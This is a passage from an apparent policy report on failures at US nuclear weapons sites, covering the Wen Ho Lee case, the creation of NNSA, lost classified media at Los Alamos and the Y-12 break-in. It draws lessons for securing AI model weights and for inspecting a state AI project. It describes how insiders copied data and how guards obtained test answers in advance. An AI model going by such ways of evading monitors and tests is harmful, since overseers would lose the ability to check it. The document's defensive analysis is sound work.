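Lee's lawyers argued that the government had singled him out because he was Chinese American. Their main witness, Robert Vrooman, the former head of counter-intelligence at Los Alamos, said that DOE had ignored white scientists with similar backgrounds and contacts. The lawyers also cited an FBI affidavit stating that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targeted ethnic Chinese people overseas.

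Reno and Freeh denied the charge and said that Lee's own conduct had drawn attention to him. Bellows also found that race had not driven the decision to focus on Lee, according to a source quoted in Gehrke's *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (2001). The Senate subcommittee pointed out that DOE's list of suspects included white people. It also questioned Vrooman's motives, since DOE had disciplined him over the failure to remove Lee's access. When senators asked him for documents to support his claim, he had none.

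The subcommittee argued that the affidavit described whom China tries to recruit and did not claim that Chinese Americans were more likely to agree. That distinction is real, but investigators who use China's preferences to decide whom to examine will still examine more Chinese Americans, whatever they think of their loyalty. Investigators also had other reasons to examine Lee, including his lies about the 1982 call and his unreported contacts. No court ruled on whether Lee's ethnicity influenced the investigation, because the government settled shortly before it was due to give the judge its records on the subject.

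The denials did not persuade everyone. After hearing of Bellows's finding, Cecilia Chang, a supporter of Lee, told Fox News, "Of course, we don't buy the report" (*Supporters of Wen Ho Lee Blast Federal Report*). A Los Alamos employee who had helped with counter-intelligence cases wrote on the staff forum that DOE profiled Asian Americans. A DOE review of bias concluded that the department could do better on ethnic sensitivity. The department's inspector general reported in 2001 that the security procedures he had examined did not support complaints of unfair treatment based on national origin.

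These reviews concern how officials behaved, so they cannot show how many Asian American scientists left the laboratories or decided not to apply. Recruitment probably depended more on what these scientists believed about the case than on what the reviews found. A government-run AI project would be more exposed to this problem than Los Alamos was, because so many leading AI researchers come from China.

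### Nine months in jail

Lee spent 278 days in jail without having been convicted of anything. Guards kept him in solitary confinement and shackled him whenever he left his cell. Until July 2000, this included his exercise time. He could see his family for one hour a week, with FBI agents listening.

In December 1999, Judge James Parker accepted the government's argument that Lee might tell someone where the tapes were. Reno and Freeh said that Lee had already destroyed evidence once, that other prisoners in the same unit were held under similar rules, and that he had left the jail on more than 90 days to meet with his lawyers.

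The case for holding Lee weakened over the following months. The FBI's lead agent admitted he had misstated evidence at the first hearing. In August 2000, after hearing the defence experts, Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold. The plea agreement then freed Lee with no monitoring. Parker apologised to Lee in court, saying that Lee had been "terribly wronged" and that the executive branch had led the judge astray.

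The Senate subcommittee supported Lee's prosecution but not his conditions in jail. It noted that the FBI had known of the tapes by June 1999 but had not tried to tap his phone before his arrest in December. That omission was strange if a few words from Lee could have endangered the country. On the day of the arrest, Lee's lawyer had offered to have him take a polygraph about the tapes, which was close to what the government eventually obtained. Reno and Freeh replied that Lee's earlier offers had come with unacceptable conditions.

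### Proving the theft of a secret in open court

The most serious charges required prosecutors to show that Lee intended to harm the United States or help another country. They had no direct evidence that he had given anything to a foreign government. They planned to infer his intent from his secrecy and the importance of what he took, so the contents of the files became part of the case.

Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the government can offer the court an unclassified substitute for a secret document. The judge decides whether the substitute is fair to the defendant. If the judge rejects it, the government can appeal before the trial, reveal the secret or drop the charge. Defence lawyers can exploit this by insisting on evidence that the government will not disclose, a tactic called "graymail". One of Lee's lawyers promised prosecutors a "long, slow death march" through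 the procedure.

The defence had legitimate reasons to discuss the files. It wanted to show that most of the material was already public, that the programs related to Lee's work and were hard to use without manuals that were not on the tapes, and that some of them had flaws. In August 2000 Parker ruled that the alleged flaws were relevant and that the defence could compare the input files with a real weapon blueprint. To answer, the government might have had to explain in public how its weapons programs worked and where they went wrong.

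Reno had assured officials at a White House meeting before the indictment that prosecutors would drop the case if the judge required the data to be shown in full in open court. She and Freeh later pointed out that the government can learn how much it will have to reveal only after it has charged someone. The subcommittee noted that prosecutors had not yet used any of their appeals and were a long way from having to drop the case over secrecy. It still thought they were right to accept a plea, but that they could very likely have had one much sooner. The plea required Lee to answer questions under oath, whereas a conviction would not have forced him to explain what had happened to the tapes.

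The FBI had let Theodore Hall go in the 1950s to protect its codebreaking. A trial of Lee might instead have exposed the weapons codes he had copied. Prosecuting someone for copying model weights might be easier in one respect, because a jury could understand that the weights had been copied without seeing them. But if the charge depended on harm or intent, the defence could ask what the model could do and how well its safeguards worked, and a government might not want to answer either question in public.

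## The 1999 security review and the creation of the National Nuclear Security Administration

Ten days after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee in March 1999, President Clinton asked his outside advisers on intelligence, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), to review security at the weapons laboratories. The board's chairman, Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led the review with three other members: a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, a theoretical physicist and a former chairman of Goldman Sachs.

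In the 90 days it was given, the Rudman panel interviewed more than 100 people, read more than 700 documents, and visited the three weapons laboratories and two weapons plants. It promised anonymity to the officials it interviewed. Its report was the first the board had written for the public in more than 35 years. The panel called DOE's record on keeping secrets the worst its members had ever encountered.

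### Guards, clearances and computers

Physical protection was good on balance. The panel found only a few cases in the laboratories' history of outsiders forcing their way in, and the laboratories had developed some of the world's most advanced security devices. DOE had overspent on some parts of physical protection. Auditors found in 1996 that Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed officer, although budget cuts had reduced guard numbers by 40 to 50 per cent.

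The panel remarked that foreign agents probably could not shoot their way into the weapons laboratories, but could apply for a pass and start a conversation. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, foreign visits to the main weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year, and visits from countries DOE considered sensitive more than tripled. In 1994, DOE headquarters let Los Alamos and Sandia skip background checks on some visitors to save money and time. The panel still wanted the visits to continue, with better controls, because some foreign scientists had done work that almost nobody else could have done.

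Controls on staff clearances and access were also weak. DOE's backlog of clearance investigations passed 120,000 in the late 1980s. One laboratory gave Q clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need secret information, and some people received access to secure areas just to shorten their walk from the car park.

In 1986, DOE inspectors warned that any authorised user at one weapons laboratory could move secret computer files to the open partition without detection, as Lee did at Los Alamos seven years later. In June 1999, after the laboratories had shut down their computers for weeks to improve security, the panel found that an employee could still copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it.

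Counter-intelligence officers often worked part-time and had little experience. DOE budgeted $3.7 million for this work in 1997 but spent only $2.3 million. The FBI lent DOE an agent in 1988 to help build a programme, but the agent could not get access to senior officials. Two more agents went back to the FBI in 1994 after similar complaints.

DOE had therefore put most of its effort into keeping outsiders out, while both the wartime spies and Lee had authorised access. Fences and guards are easy to inspect and seldom interfere with research, which may be why they did better than controls on files and staff. A state AI project could easily repeat this mistake by building a well-guarded data centre and leaving its own engineers free to copy the model weights.

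### Nobody in charge for long

When the panel asked senior DOE officials who they were accountable to, they usually answered "It depends". Until a reorganisation in early 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organisations. Several offices shared the security budget, so managers could spend the money on other things. The problem was older than DOE. In 1949 the security director of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the laboratories, complained after resigning that the field offices had taken most of his authority.

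Reforms also lapsed when leaders left. DOE had nine Secretaries in its first 22 years, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described how staff defeated changes by waiting. In 1990 a task force set up by Secretary James Watkins severely criticised security, but its proposals faded under a new administration. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of proposals in 1996, and his successors dropped it. According to AIP's *Big Changes in Store for DOE Weapons Labs* (1999), Rudman told senators that a broken lock on a door protecting sensitive nuclear information took 35 months to repair.

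DOE was slow to carry out even a presidential order. In February 1998 Clinton directed it to set up a separate counter-intelligence office under a senior FBI official, but the laboratories did not receive the plan for carrying out the order until March 1999. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board blamed resistance by DOE staff. A gap in leadership probably caused some of the delay, since one Secretary resigned in June 1998 and the next, Bill Richardson, did not take office until August.

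The panel was more cautious about what spies had taken. It said the damage was unknown and perhaps unknowable, and it rejected claims both that China had obtained very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88 warhead. It accused people in the public debate of presenting possible damage as probable disaster, and added, "Enough is enough." It also thought Richardson had gone too far in assuring Americans that their nuclear secrets were now safe.

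The panel was less careful when it explained why security was poor. It called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", in which the space agency NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had combined good science with respectable security, while DOE had not. But neither agency kept the designs of the country's warheads, and the panel did not show that foreign spies had tried as hard to infiltrate them. The panel gave much better evidence that DOE's security was weak than that a new structure would fix it.

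### Inside the department or outside it

The government had considered moving the laboratories before. A federal study in 1976 weighed giving them to the Defense Department, making them a separate agency or leaving them in place. Congress left them in place, and a review in 1985 ended the same way. The Rudman panel wanted nuclear weapons research to stay under civilian control, so it ruled out the Defense Department. That left three options in June 1999.

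| Option | Head reports to | Models | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new under secretary, but no separate agency | Secretary of Energy | None named | Richardson |
| A semi-autonomous agency inside DOE | Secretary of Energy | DARPA and the National Security Agency, both in the Defense Department | Leading senators and the Rudman panel |
| A fully independent agency | The President | NASA and the National Science Foundation | Acceptable to the Rudman panel |

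The panel's report stated no preference between the two kinds of agency. According to AIP, however, Rudman told a Senate hearing about a week later that the panel had not recommended independence because it might harm the laboratories' work outside weapons. This seems to have been a stronger position than the report's, which expected a new agency in either form to keep close scientific contact with DOE's other laboratories.

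Richardson shared the concern about other research but thought even a semi-autonomous agency went too far. He asked senators not to "build a Berlin Wall between our science and defense programs". He had earlier said he would recommend a presidential veto, but by the end of the hearing he offered to work out a solution. In the House, John Dingell warned that a new agency would probably make matters worse, a colleague recalled in the House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing *DOE for the 21st Century* (2017).

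Congress created NNSA in late 1999 as a "separately organized" part of DOE. The law gave the NNSA Administrator a headquarters staff separate from DOE's. The panel had also wanted the agency's head to serve a fixed term of at least five years that did not line up with presidential elections, so that staff could no longer wait for reformers to leave. In 2020, reviewers were still asking for a fixed term.

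The panel had wanted to cut the laboratories' ties to DOE's field offices as well, because it thought the offices had become a second headquarters. In testimony to Congress about its reorganisation, however, NNSA (2002) said it would move key decisions from headquarters to the field, closer to the work, and remove needless detail from its instructions to contractors.

### Two staffs for one job

The first outside assessment came from a commission that Richardson set up in October 2000, after a second security scandal at Los Alamos. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, led its 19 members and described their findings in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He wrote that DOE's management problems were older than the scandals and that the reforms that followed had made them "dramatically worse".

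Counter-intelligence was his clearest example. DOE now had one programme for the department and another for NNSA, each with its own chief. Catching a spy often depends on connecting small pieces of information, so splitting the work between two offices was a serious mistake, especially after the Lee case.

Congress ordered a broader review after oversight failures at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee. Norman Augustine, a former head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, led the twelve-member panel. Mies had earlier led an 18-month review of security at NNSA sites (Mies 2005). In April 2014, he and Augustine told senators that the "NNSA experiment" had failed (Augustine and Mies 2014, *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*).

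Their main complaint about the structure was duplication. NNSA had its own staff for functions such as security, safety and finance, but DOE still required major NNSA decisions to pass through the department's offices. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) quotes a field official who told the Augustine-Mies panel that there was no clear route of appeal and no single place where anyone weighed costs against benefits. Too many people could stop work, and those responsible for finishing it often had their decisions overturned.

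The panel unanimously opposed giving NNSA full independence. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, argued that no Secretary could be expected to give up control of more than 40 per cent of the department's budget, or of weapons whose safety and performance the Secretary must personally certify each year. The panel proposed replacing NNSA with an office inside DOE. The Secretary would set policy, and a director serving at least six years would carry it out with a single staff. GAO also rejected calls for a separate agency, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, but asked DOE to clearly define NNSA's status within the department.

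Frank Klotz, then the NNSA Administrator, "categorically" rejected the claim that the agency was a failed experiment, Exchange Monitor reported. He pointed to its work on maintaining warheads and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which Augustine and Mies had also praised. They had praised Naval Reactors, the part of NNSA that develops propulsion for the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, as world-class. Since Naval Reactors belonged to the same agency as the offices they criticised, semi-autonomy cannot fully explain the poor performance. Mies said the deeper problems were cultural and that Congress had been naive to think a new agency alone would solve them.

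Congress did not pass the proposed changes to the law. DOE and NNSA instead rewrote their directives on who was responsible for what. A National Academies panel that followed the reforms from 2016 to 2020 found more trust between NNSA and its contractors and better relations with the Defense Department, but called the progress "fragile". It advised against another restructuring. The panel relied heavily on interviews, partly because NNSA's plan for the reforms was of little use for measuring progress. Its findings are therefore good evidence of better working relationships, but they do not show that secrets were safer.

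Reorganising without a way to measure the results has continued. In July 2022 NNSA put infrastructure and safety into separate offices. According to CBRNE Central, senior NNSA officials told GAO that the change was not meant to solve any particular management problem. GAO asked the agency to set goals and measures for it.

### Who should run security

All these reviews had to consider whether the managers who ran the science should also be responsible for security. In May 1999 Richardson had created a central security office that reported directly to him. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board doubted that the head of this office could enforce much, because he would need a council to approve his policies. He had no seat on the council, and most of its members were the programme managers whom those policies would bind.

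The Rudman panel preferred the system at the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that buys and operates American spy satellites. The office's security chief set policy and checked whether people followed it, but programme managers had to carry it out and were held responsible for any breach. Security officers took part in planning from the start and had a vote equal to a programme manager's. Most security costs were part of each satellite's budget, so managers could not treat security as optional.

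The case for copying this system was fairly weak. The panel cited a senior CIA official who considered it the best in the government, and understood that a forthcoming review agreed. Satellite contractors work towards a defined product, but researchers often cannot predict which data they will need or whom they will need to consult, so it is harder to settle all the security rules for their work at the planning stage.

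Hamre's commission wanted to make each laboratory director responsible for both science and security. Headquarters would set policy and check results but not dictate methods. The commission had found that scientists and security staff no longer trusted each other. Security staff wrote detailed rules because they thought scientists were careless, and scientists thought the rules existed mainly to prove compliance. After the scandals, DOE had also imposed weapons-laboratory measures on laboratories that did no secret work. Hamre argued for protecting a few sensitive "islands" well instead of guarding the whole "ocean" around them.

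Augustine and Mies also found that a separate chain led some support offices to treat their function as a mission in itself, which encouraged delay and excessive caution. An official who can block an experiment but gets no credit when it succeeds has little reason to approve it. In 2016 DOE adopted a policy that made programme managers responsible for weighing security, safety and environmental risks together.

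Yet most of the failures that the Rudman panel described happened while the people running the science had a great deal of control. They had spent security money on other work, given whole workforces security clearances for convenience and paid little attention to counter-intelligence. Few were penalised. A 1998 assessment found that, short of ending a contract, DOE had no adequate way to reward or punish contractors for their daily security work. Making a research director responsible for security does little good unless somebody else can detect and penalise failures.

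The Rudman panel tried to provide for this. Under its proposal, security officers would work under programme managers day to day but also report to the agency's security chief on whether managers were following policy. The agency's director would settle disputes, and an independent board would monitor everyone's performance. Hamre's warning that an officer with two supervisors may be ineffective applies here too, but the risk is smaller when the supervisors have different jobs and one person above them can settle disagreements.

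This arrangement is the most convincing of those proposed, and it would suit a government AI project better than a research director with sole control or a distant security office. The person who approves access to model weights should understand the researchers' work, but also needs a way to report a director who skips precautions to meet a deadline.

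## Missing computer drives and the 2004 work stoppage at Los Alamos

On 7 May 2000, eleven months after the Rudman panel reported, a wildfire threatened Los Alamos. Staff went to a vault in X Division to secure two computer hard drives and found them missing. This was the first of three failures in six years to keep track of secret data on portable media, and the second led the director to stop work across the laboratory.

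### Two drives behind a photocopier

Each drive was about the size of a deck of cards and fit into a laptop. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, a group of weapons scientists and engineers who are on call to disarm terrorists' nuclear devices. They held information that could help someone design a bomb, and nobody had encrypted them, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report*.

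The rules required staff to report a loss within eight hours. They took more than three weeks to report this one, and in that time checked whether a sister laboratory had the drives for an exercise. The Los Alamos director did not hear of the loss until 1 June. On 16 June the drives turned up behind a photocopier in X Division, in an area that investigators had already searched. Staff had last done a full inventory of the team's equipment in January, and the FBI suspected that the drives had been missing since late March, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000).

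Energy Secretary Richardson asked two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton, to review the case. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), did not try to name a culprit and said that nobody knew where the drives had been. An official told the Los Angeles Times that someone had probably been afraid to come forward and had dropped the drives behind the copier (*Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*). That is a guess, though it fits where they were found.

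Twenty-six team members had unrestricted access to the vault, which the team shared with another programme, according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000). Nobody was clearly in charge of security there. Laboratory managers thought DOE was responsible, while some DOE officials thought the laboratory was. The University of California's contract made the university responsible, but a former chairman of its advisory committee on the laboratories told Baker and Hamilton that he had not known this.

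They recommended encryption, bar codes and a record of everything that entered or left a vault. They also wanted stronger protection for collections of secrets, because a drive holding many Secret documents is more dangerous than any one of those documents.

The journalist William Broad reported that Los Alamos considered disciplining staff. Baker and Hamilton were more worried about the effect of the criminal investigation. Some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. Others said DOE had once encouraged them to report more violations, then pursued them when the numbers rose. Baker and Hamilton wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy, arguing that people who fear prison for a mistake will hide it.

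### Two disks that never existed

In December 2003 Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks, which staff had probably destroyed without recording it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. Another disk, also due for destruction, went missing in May 2004. On 7 July staff reported two more missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. The director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work with removable media on 15 July and nearly all other work the next day. DOE then halted work with the most sensitive removable media at all its sites, most of which resumed it within six weeks.

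The two disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory for disks they expected to make but never made, according to a memo by the deputy energy secretary quoted in The Spokesman-Review. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reported that the employees responsible later falsified the inventory to hide the error. The memo is dated January 2005, but Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) reported that news that the disks might not exist was circulating by mid-August 2004.

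A union official told the Los Angeles Times (*Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*) that missing items usually turned up, and that staff often kept quiet about them because they feared the consequences. Baker and Hamilton had warned of this, although nobody has shown that fear led to the false records.

### What ten months cost

The stoppage lasted just over ten months, from 16 July 2004 to 27 May 2005, but few people were idle for that long. Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities. The 341 low-risk ones included office work and unclassified computing, and managers let all of them resume by 18 August. They let the 25 moderately hazardous ones resume by mid-December. Most of the 18 riskiest, which included work with nuclear materials and removable media, restarted between October and February.

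The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, while NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. Both had to estimate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the stoppage. The laboratory counted only the share of a unit's work that was still suspended, while NNSA treated the whole unit as stopped until all its work had resumed. If a unit cost $10,000 a day in wages and only the riskiest tenth of its work was still suspended, the laboratory would have counted $1,000 for that day and NNSA the full $10,000. NNSA also added a share of the cost of management and support for the suspended work.

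| Cost, in millions of dollars | Laboratory | NNSA ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in research programmes | 74 | 196 |
| Wages in support functions | 23 | Included below |
| Materials, subcontractors and other | 24 | 20 |
| Share of support costs | 0 | 154 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

GAO accepted neither figure and gave no estimate of its own. It calculated that including the missing support costs would have raised the laboratory's total to about $155 million. The true cost was therefore probably between $155 million and $370 million, or 8 to 19 per cent of the laboratory's annual operating cost. Other DOE sites reported another $13.2 million in costs from their own halt.

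Much of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the disks or the laser. Los Alamos sent visiting researchers home from its magnet laboratory and cancelled a course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom went into the field untrained. Because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a component, Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, which must be replaced regularly in every warhead. Los Alamos kept its supercomputers running for other laboratories, but its own scientists could not use them for classified work until mid-September.

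The stoppage helped staff find 430 problems serious enough to fix before restarting and 3,047 more to fix later, and almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. Nanos also had reasons beyond the missing disks, since the laboratory had recorded 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in a year. But NNSA's manager at the site, who supported his decision, had earlier discussed pausing one facility at a time, which would probably have found most of the same problems for much less money. The stoppage also did not end the habit of concealing problems. In June 2005 an employee inhaled acid fumes and went to hospital but did not tell managers for seven weeks.

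The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) paid the University of California $2.9 million of a possible $8.7 million fee for the year. The agency's *NNSA Imposes Major Fee Penalty* (2005) called this the largest fee cut ever imposed on a national laboratory. But NNSA disputed only $14.3 million of the stoppage costs that the university could reclaim from the government, so taxpayers bore nearly all of the cost.

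### Fewer disks and central libraries

The technical remedy was to reduce the number of items Los Alamos had to track. After the losses of late 2003, the lab moved data from disks to secure networks, destroyed the disks and cut its holdings from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000. During the stoppage it cut them to 20,000 and put these in 20 central libraries, where security specialists took inventory every day (NNSA later allowed weekly checks). The larger cut therefore came before the stoppage and did not depend on it.

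The longer-term plan was to switch to diskless workstations, which have no storage of their own and display and process files kept on a central server. This leaves no drive to lose, and the server can record who opens each file. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had announced the plan in May 2004, two months before the stoppage, according to Nextgov (2004). The target date was 2009, according to the watchdog group POGO.

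### A copy nobody had counted

In September 2005 a subcontractor began scanning classified documents at Los Alamos to build a searchable archive for weapons researchers. Its employees worked in a vault-type room that also held one of the media libraries. On 17 October 2006, two months after the project ended, police responding to a drug-related call searched the home of one of these employees, who had since left the firm. They found a memory stick with images of classified documents, along with printed pages. The student newspaper The UCSD Guardian put the total at 1,219 pages and described the employee as a 22-year-old former archivist.

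Custodians could not have found this copy by counting the disks in the library, because it had never been there. The classified computers in the room had open USB ports, and a person with a memory stick could create a new piece of removable media in minutes. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, the laboratory had bought computer racks with locks after an earlier incident in 2002. Locking the racks would have blocked access to the ports, but managers decided that racks inside vaults could stay unlocked because the computers in them held no removable media.

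In spring 2006, staff in a discussion group on diskless computing warned in emails, copied to NNSA's site office, that anyone could plug a recording device into an open port. Richardson had ordered the laboratory in 1999 to make copying data this way physically impossible, but DOE never wrote the order into its policy. The site office had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to review the contractor's computer systems, and these reviewers did not visit the systems. Independent inspectors normally came every two years but had not come for about four, partly because of the stoppage Nanos ordered in 2004 for the sake of security. An inspection during that time might have found the open ports.

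The Inspector General judged deliberate rule-breaking to be the root cause, but also called the security framework "seriously flawed". NNSA fined the University of California $3 million. The university had at first denied breaking the rules, arguing that the culprit worked for a subcontractor, according to SC Media's *Los Alamos breach to cost University of California $2.8 million*. It then accepted responsibility and settled for $2.8 million. Government Technology reported that NNSA also proposed a $300,000 penalty for the consortium that had taken over the laboratory in June 2006, and that the Energy Secretary ordered the consortium to make specific repairs or risk fines of up to $100,000 a day.

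Later audits found fewer disks but continuing problems with records and access. By 2008 Los Alamos had just over 4,300 pieces of removable media, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). Auditors doubted that the improvements would last, because the fixes the laboratory had been ordered to make were short-term and the contractor's annual fee did little to reward lasting ones. Another GAO report that year described nine items that the laboratory could not find after moving its media to a different building. It had probably destroyed them before the move. In 2009 auditors found that users of the classified network could open more files than their work required, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009).

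The remedy solved the problem of too many disks in too many places, but it moved the risk to the network and the computer ports, where the laboratory was slower to act.

### Counting copies of model weights

The inventory did not detect the loss of the drives in 2000, which came to light because of a wildfire, or the memory stick, which police found during a search. Its alarms over ten disks in 2003, two in July 2004 and nine items after that seem to have come from bad records. Staff who see this pattern will reasonably assume that the next missing item is also a clerical error, which helps a thief.

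An AI project would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that engineers save at intervals to resume after a failure or study how the model changed. Researchers copy, alter and delete them. If people had to log each one by hand, the register would soon list checkpoints that a failed job never wrote and omit copies that somebody made in a hurry.

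The storage system should therefore update the register itself whenever it writes, copies or deletes a file, and automatically check the register against the files it holds. The 2006 case suggests closing the ports and other exits first, because even an accurate register of authorised copies would not reveal an unauthorised one. The large size of checkpoints offers limited protection, since a pocket-sized drive can now hold several terabytes. Encrypting stored checkpoints and keeping the keys elsewhere would also make a lost drive far less serious, as it would have in 2000.

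A project also needs to decide in advance how much work to stop when its count of model checkpoints doesn't match the register. If weights may be leaving the building, cutting all outgoing connections for a few hours is sensible and does little harm. After that, managers should be able to freeze the storage and accounts involved and let other work continue. A blanket halt would especially disrupt alignment researchers, because they need many versions of a model and would probably cause many of the mismatches. They would also have the most reason to hide a mismatch if reporting it could shut down everyone's work. A project that wants honest counts should treat a prompt report of a missing checkpoint as routine and punish only people who falsify the register.

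## The Y-12 break-in and the management of contractors

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut their way into the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached the building where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. Y-12 is a production plant, not a laboratory, but NNSA hires contractors to run it under the same kind of contract. The plant's security budget that year was about $150 million, and NNSA officials considered the plant one of their best-performing sites.

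### Alarms that nobody checked

The main account of that night is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). It counts three fences, while AIP's *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing* (2012) counts four. Guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off around the building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

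An officer inside the building searched the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. NNSA allowed only fixed cameras for this job, partly because intruders can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists cutting through the fences, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists began hitting the outer wall with a hammer, guards mistook them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without warning.

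The activists had time to mark the building with spray paint, human blood and crime-scene tape, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a supervisor's phone call, and said he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or guard it from them, and he let them fetch things from their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control.

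A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months before the break-in. DOE required contractors to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 put its cameras in a lower category, and NNSA's own policy set no deadline. One detection feature would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was not working either. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because staff tested only whether it was sending a signal. AIP reported that after the break-in, one camera only needed to be switched on and another took a day to repair.

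When a device failed, Y-12 relied on "compensatory measures", which usually meant sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded. This is reasonable for a day or two, but Y-12 had come to use it in place of timely repairs. There were also so many false alarms that a senior NNSA security official thought the guards had become complacent. Guards often discovered that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

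Money was part of the problem, although Y-12 was not short of it. The guard company had ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced others after NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. Meanwhile, an $85 million programme to install new security technology was using maintenance workers who should have been repairing the old equipment.

Two companies shared responsibility for security. B&W Y-12, the operating contractor, managed the alarms, cameras and fences, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. WSI raised many concerns about the new technology and in some cases recommended delaying it. B&W's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait. Neither company could overrule the other. Only NNSA had authority over both, and its local staff believed they should not interfere.

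After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the operating contractor. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman told the House Armed Services Committee that the six most senior managers at the two companies had retired or lost their posts at Y-12, and that five guards had been fired, demoted or suspended. NNSA also reassigned two of its own security officials. Michael Turner, a subcommittee chairman, complained that as far as he could tell, the only person fired was the first officer on the scene.

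### The examination in the patrol car

DOE sent its independent inspectors to Y-12 a month after the break-in, partly to test what the guards knew. On the night of 29 August, an inspector riding in a guard supervisor's vehicle found a copy of the next day's written test, and the guards had the answers as well.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how guards got the test. The inspectors had emailed it to B&W and to NNSA's local office to check that the questions were accurate. B&W forwarded it to a manager at the guard company, who passed it to two officers. By the next day, one of the officers was circulating it to shift captains as a study aid. His email warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard "to have these in hand during an audit". The guard company's formal response to B&W later included a second version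 of the email without those words, which the officer said he had printed by mistake.

Everyone involved denied intending to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but found their testimony hard to believe. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), the guard company lost its work at Y-12. The Inspector General had already reported in 2004 that two guards at Oak Ridge saw computer simulations of a performance test in advance, and had heard of similar abuses going back to the mid-1980s.

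The inspectors had shown the test to the contractor because federal officials at the site often knew too little about guard work to check it. The federal security official at Y-12 who received a copy thought it was not his role to comment. NNSA blamed one contractor employee for abusing a position of trust. The Inspector General replied that the inspectors would not have needed to give the contractor the test if federal staff had been better informed, which seems right. Inspectors of a state AI project could easily end up in the same position, because most of the people who know a new model well enough to check a safety test are the ones who built it. The inspectors could ask developers about individual facts without handing over the whole test.

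### "Eyes on, hands off"

NNSA has required its contractors to assess their own performance since 2007. Under this "contractor assurance system", each contractor inspects its own work, records faults, tracks repairs and measures results, and federal officials can see the information. GAO compares this to quality assurance in private industry. The system has an appeal for an agency with so few staff of its own.

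Federal officials could then oversee an activity by inspecting it themselves or by reading the reports from the contractor's system. Under a 2011 NNSA policy, they were to choose the balance based on the danger of the activity, the quality of the contractor's system and the contractor's past performance. For the most dangerous activities, including nuclear security, they were to keep inspecting directly, according to GAO.

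Officials at Y-12 understood the policy differently. They told the Inspector General that once the contractor had recorded a fault and arranged a compensatory measure, they could not make it repair the fault. One said they had instructions to evaluate only whether the contractor accomplished the mission, not how it did the work. Federal staff called this approach "eyes on, hands off", according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013).

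They probably understood what headquarters wanted, even if they misread the written policy. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who had been acting head of NNSA's security office, told Congress that under "eyes on, hands off" federal staff were "not really to interact with the contractor in executing security duties". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that she argued nuclear security is a federal responsibility and that officials should tell contractors exactly how to do it.

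The same arrangement explains the good ratings. B&W assessed its own security and found that it worked. NNSA's site office based its quarterly reports on that assessment, and headquarters based its rating on the quarterly reports. To a reader in Washington, these documents would have seemed to confirm each other independently, although they all depended on the contractor's assessment. Representative Loretta Sanchez told the House Armed Services Committee that the contractor even drafted its own annual evaluation. Its security work was rated "excellent" for fiscal year 2011, which contributed to a fee of $51 million.

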